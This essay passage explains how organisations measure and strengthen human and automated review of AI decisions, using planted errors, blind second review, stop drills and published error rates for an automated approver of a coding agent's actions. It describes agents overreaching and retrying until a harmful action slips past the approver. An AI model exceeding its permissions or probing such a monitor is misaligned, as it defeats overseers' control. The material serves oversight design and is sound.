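If a delay is dangerous, the organisation should do whatever is least harmful while it investigates, which may mean letting the action go ahead. Suppose a program approves a €600 housing payment, but a caseworker has a vague feeling that the claim is fraudulent and puts the chance at 10%. If the agency can't get the money back, paying now loses €60 on average. If she holds the payment for two weeks, an honest claimant has a 10% chance of losing his home, at a cost of at least €3,000. The average harm from holding it is at least 0.9 × 0.1 × €3,000 = €270, so she should pay him and investigate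 afterwards.

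## How can an organisation test and improve its veto?

An organisation that lets its reviewers pause an AI's decisions must still check whether they pause the right ones. The override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is very weak evidence of whether their judgements are correct.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, but that figure alone doesn't show how well they catch harmful ones. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of the same 10,000 requests from an AI agent, 300 of which are harmful. The first reads carefully and rejects exactly the 300 harmful requests. The second rejects 300 at random, so she stops about 9 harmful requests and 291 harmless ones.

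A high override rate can be just as misleading, because many of the overrides may be mistakes. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so about two in three overrides were mistakes. With one version of the interface, people overrode 44% of the wrong advice and 32% of the correct advice. With another, they overrode 35% of the wrong advice and 23% of the correct advice. People using the second version objected less often but were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

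Officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Only about 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. A high-risk rating can still be reasonable even if most people who receive it never reoffend. If only 5% of other prisoners reoffended, for example, an 18% chance would be unusually high. To judge whether the officials should have disagreed more often, someone would need to know which ratings were wrong.

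### Planting errors

An organisation can test its veto by inserting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer stops. The experiment with 1,053 testers did this once per person, and many airports do it throughout the day.

Airports test their screeners with a method called threat image projection. A computer adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' real bags, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately tells her whether it had added one. If it had, she looks at the bag again without the added image. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

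In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert attempts to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items. Overall, the screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats the screeners would catch.

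One reason may be that some planted images look fake, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. The effect seems small. The paper estimated that screeners would miss 12.8% of planted items, instead of 11.7%, if every item lined up naturally with the rest of the bag.

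Familiarity with the planted images is another problem. The screeners' hit rate on these images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had started to recognise the images. The researchers recommend replacing the easy ones.

Planted errors also make errors more common, which may help reviewers stay ready to find them. But an airport screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells her it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore think airports still need covert tests, which can also check how well staff search bags by hand.

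#### How many are enough?

Suppose a reviewer stops 30 of 50 planted errors. Her hit rate is 60%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky. For a hit rate *H* measured on *n* planted errors, the approximate 95% interval is

*H* ± 1.96 × √[*H*(1 − *H*)/*n*],

which here runs from 46% to 74%. She may miss more than half of all errors or catch nearly three quarters. If she stopped 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%.

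Comparing individual reviewers takes many planted errors too. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 required 125 images per screener on average, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. They advise reaching at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. A manager can therefore learn something about a team from fifty planted errors per reviewer, but the individual scores are a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

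### False alarms and blind second review

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so to measure a reviewer's false alarm rate, the organisation also has to plant decisions it knows are correct. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate this rate because the airport's system only counted rejected bags, and screeners often reject a bag for a harmless breach of the rules, such as an oversized bottle. Some systems avoid the problem by showing complete stored images of bags that contain no threat.

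Suppose the reviewer who caught 30 of 50 planted errors also stops 5 of 100 planted correct decisions. Her hit rate is 60% and her false alarm rate is 5%. If 2% of the AI's real decisions are wrong, the break-even formula gives 49 × 0.05/0.60, or about 4.1. Her vetoes are worthwhile if an error does more than about four times as much harm as a needless stop.

Planted errors can only test for mistakes that somebody has imagined. Before Allegheny County discovered its faulty database queries, for example, staff there would probably not have thought to plant a risk score based on false zeros.

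A blind second review can find mistakes that nobody expected. The organisation gives a random sample of real decisions to another reviewer, who doesn't know what the AI or the first reviewer decided. If the two reviewers disagree, someone investigates. The sample must include approvals, because they contain the missed errors. Suppose the organisation checks 200 approvals and finds that 4 were wrong. The error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%, so 10,000 approvals probably contain between 100 and 500 missed errors. This estimate could still be too low, because both reviewers may overlook the same kind of mistake.

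The reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an error. The tutors who spent three months commenting on an AI learning assistant had no such standard, and one of them noticed having objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't settle this, so somebody with authority over the system has to decide what it should do. Until then, a second review mostly measures differences of opinion among reviewers.

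### Which remedies work?

#### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, which may mean that they look at plans more carefully. But an agent can depart from a plan after someone approves it, so software still has to check each action against the plan.

A company can reduce the number of decisions people have to make by sorting actions according to the harm they could do. In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can inspect and undo them later. Only the remaining actions go to the automated approver. A company could sort actions the same way to decide which ones a person needs to see.

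#### Independent information

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could compare a score with the caller's account and the family's records, but such information helps only if people use it. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified an AI's recommendations affected the quality of their decisions. It concluded that both the software and the organisation of the work matter.

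A reviewer should also be able to say that she isn't sure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people with access to AI advice withheld judgement less often than people without it and were about 18 percentage points less accurate. Raising the stakes did not significantly change either effect. A "hold" button next to "approve" and "refuse" would at least give reviewers a routine way to say they're unsure, though the experiment didn't test one.

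#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Early results for this remedy were encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 participants who were asked to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

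When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the other three designs together. But people using those three designs chose the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Over all the questions, people were no more accurate with the three designs than when they saw the suggestion at once, and they found the designs more complex. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the three designs also made people reject more correct suggestions. The three did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't favour judging first over a simple delay.

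Agudo and colleagues had 150 people judge criminal cases from witness statements. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. Once the first group had seen the assessment, only 43.2% gave the right final answer. That was not significantly better than the other group, 34.2% of whom were right when they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. When the AI was right, people who judged before seeing its assessment were less accurate than those who judged after.

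Other results are just as mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites one study that found no difference in accuracy between judging first and seeing the AI's answer first. It also cites studies in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such interventions did not reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In the Marburg trial, doctors who judged first did worse, if anything.

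When a reviewer judges a case before seeing the AI's answer, this seems to protect her first answer from the AI's influence better than her final one. An organisation could therefore record her first answer and, if it conflicts with the AI's, ask a colleague to decide instead of inviting her to change her mind. It could test whether this works by planting errors in the AI's answers.

#### Training on known errors

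Practice on known errors gives reviewers prompt feedback, which their ordinary work often lacks. Schwaninger and Wales describe software that trains airport screeners and gets harder as they improve. General warnings about bias may help less. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision, such as checklists, improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common pitfalls did.

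To see whether the training works, the organisation should test reviewers on errors they haven't seen before. It should also collect new examples whenever the developer changes the model, because the changed model may fail in different ways.

#### Stop drills

Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices a problem, but not whether anyone can halt the system. In a drill, staff receive a realistic alarm and have to stop a copy of the agent, including its helpers and scheduled jobs. An observer times each stage, from noticing the alarm to the stop taking effect, so the organisation knows which stage to shorten.

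The argument for drills is based more on past failures than on experiments. Knight Capital had no procedure for halting its faulty program, and a drill would probably have revealed this on a day when nothing was at stake.

#### Protection from reprisal

Nurses tend to act earlier in workplaces where colleagues take their worries seriously, although this doesn't prove that this support is the cause. An employer can promise not to punish people who stop the system needlessly but in good faith. It can then check whether people believe the promise by comparing how often they object before and after a stop that turned out to be unnecessary. If they object much less afterwards, they may have learned that stopping the system gets them into trouble.

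Test scores can themselves become a threat to staff. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results on planted images. A score from only 50 images depends partly on chance, so an employer who uses it this way will sometimes penalise screeners who were just unlucky.

### The reviewer's job

Reviewers also have to find the work tolerable enough to keep doing it properly. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of people from psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests, then designed a better interface on paper. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

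Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or looked for points the AI was likely to have awarded wrongly. They wanted a clearly defined role, insight into how the AI decides, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with colleagues. The researchers developed these wishes into twelve design considerations, but the workshops did not show which designs help people catch more errors.

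Faas and colleagues put some of these ideas into practice in their three-month study of tutors, published in October 2026. The eight tutors had found the work repetitive, and for about the last three weeks the researchers gave them six changes to try. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also liked getting comments on their own feedback and seeing the assistant change in response to it, but wanted both more often. They had less to say about a list for saving conversations and a way to message students.

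Seven of the eight tutors rated their mastery of the task higher afterwards, but the tutors still doubted that their comments made a difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't make up for an organisation that seldom acts on what reviewers tell it. The study didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught. The filter could make oversight worse if everyone avoids the dull conversations, so reviewers should still receive some cases at random.

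### Handing approvals to a model

An organisation can also let a model handle routine approvals. Claude Code's automated approver works in two stages. A fast filter, which is set to block if in doubt, gives a yes or no answer. If it blocks an action, the model considers the same action again and reasons it through. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overreaching actions missed (52 tested) | Simulated data thefts missed (1,000 tested) |
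|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 30%, because it comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic took these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

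The best argument for an automated approver is that it can check every action without getting tired. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. It is much easier to test than a person, since a company can give it thousands of planted errors overnight. Its false alarms do little harm, because the agent usually tries another way. If one action in 10,000 overreaches, then at the March error rates, blocking is worthwhile when such an action does more than about 48 times as much harm as a needless block. Deleting someone's work would easily exceed that threshold.

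An agent that can keep trying may eventually get a harmful action past the approver. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the risk is a good reason to limit them. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or shuts down if no user is present.

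An organisation can also improve the approver. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial cases designed to expose its weaknesses, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. Anthropic reports that the approver's miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%. Neither figure predicts how often it fails in ordinary use. Anthropic also tried to stop the approver from mistaking a user's vague remark for permission, but as of March it had found no rewording of the approver's instructions that did more good than harm.

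Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice assumes that the reviewer is careful, which is more realistic if the model hasn't already sent her hundreds of trivial requests.

### An example: an agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. About 100 of them are large or unusual enough to need a person's approval. The shop could set up its veto like this:

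| Part of the design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A person must approve refunds of €100 or more, a customer's second refund within 30 days, and payments to a new bank account. Any employee can also hold a refund that seems wrong. |
| Default | Other refunds go out an hour after the agent approves them. Refunds that need approval stay unpaid until a person gives it. |
| Time limit | An unread request goes to a supervisor after four working hours. A hold lasts up to two working days, and then the shop pays unless someone has found a reason to refuse. |
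| Stop control | A button that any employee can press cuts the agent's access to the payment service and freezes refunds that haven't gone out. The same thing happens automatically if refunds exceed €5,000 in ten minutes. Only a supervisor can restart the agent. |
| Record | The system saves the agent's proposal, the facts on the reviewer's screen, her first answer, the final decision, the time she took and any later complaint. She needs a reason to refuse a refund but not to hold one. |
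| Tests | Reviewers get three planted errors and three planted correct requests a day. A colleague blindly reviews 50 real decisions a week, including refusals. Staff hold a stop drill every month, sometimes without warning. |

The reviewer's screen shows the order, the delivery record and the customer's bank details, all taken directly from the shop's database. She chooses "approve", "refuse" or "hold" before she sees the agent's recommendation, and she never sees its arguments. If she and the agent disagree, a colleague decides. The payment service recognises the planted requests and never pays them, whatever she answers. After she answers each one, the software tells her it was a test.

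At four minutes each, the 100 real requests and six planted ones take about seven hours a day, which four employees could share. The shop also has to decide how long each turn lasts. The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The shop could start with 30-minute turns and compare the hit rates in the first and second halves.

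In 60 working days, the team would see 180 planted errors. A hit rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Each employee would have seen only about 45 planted errors, too few to rank employees fairly. The shop should decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. For example, if the team catches fewer than half of the planted errors, staff could handle large refunds without the agent until they find out why.

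The shop can also use the results to decide where to pay for a second reviewer. Suppose 2% of the large requests are wrong, the first reviewer catches 60% of them, and a second would catch 60% of the rest. The second reviewer would then save an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48%, of the value of each refund. Four minutes of her time cost about €1.70 at €25 an hour, so, ignoring her false alarms, a second review pays for itself on refunds above about €350. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the shop should set the limit higher.
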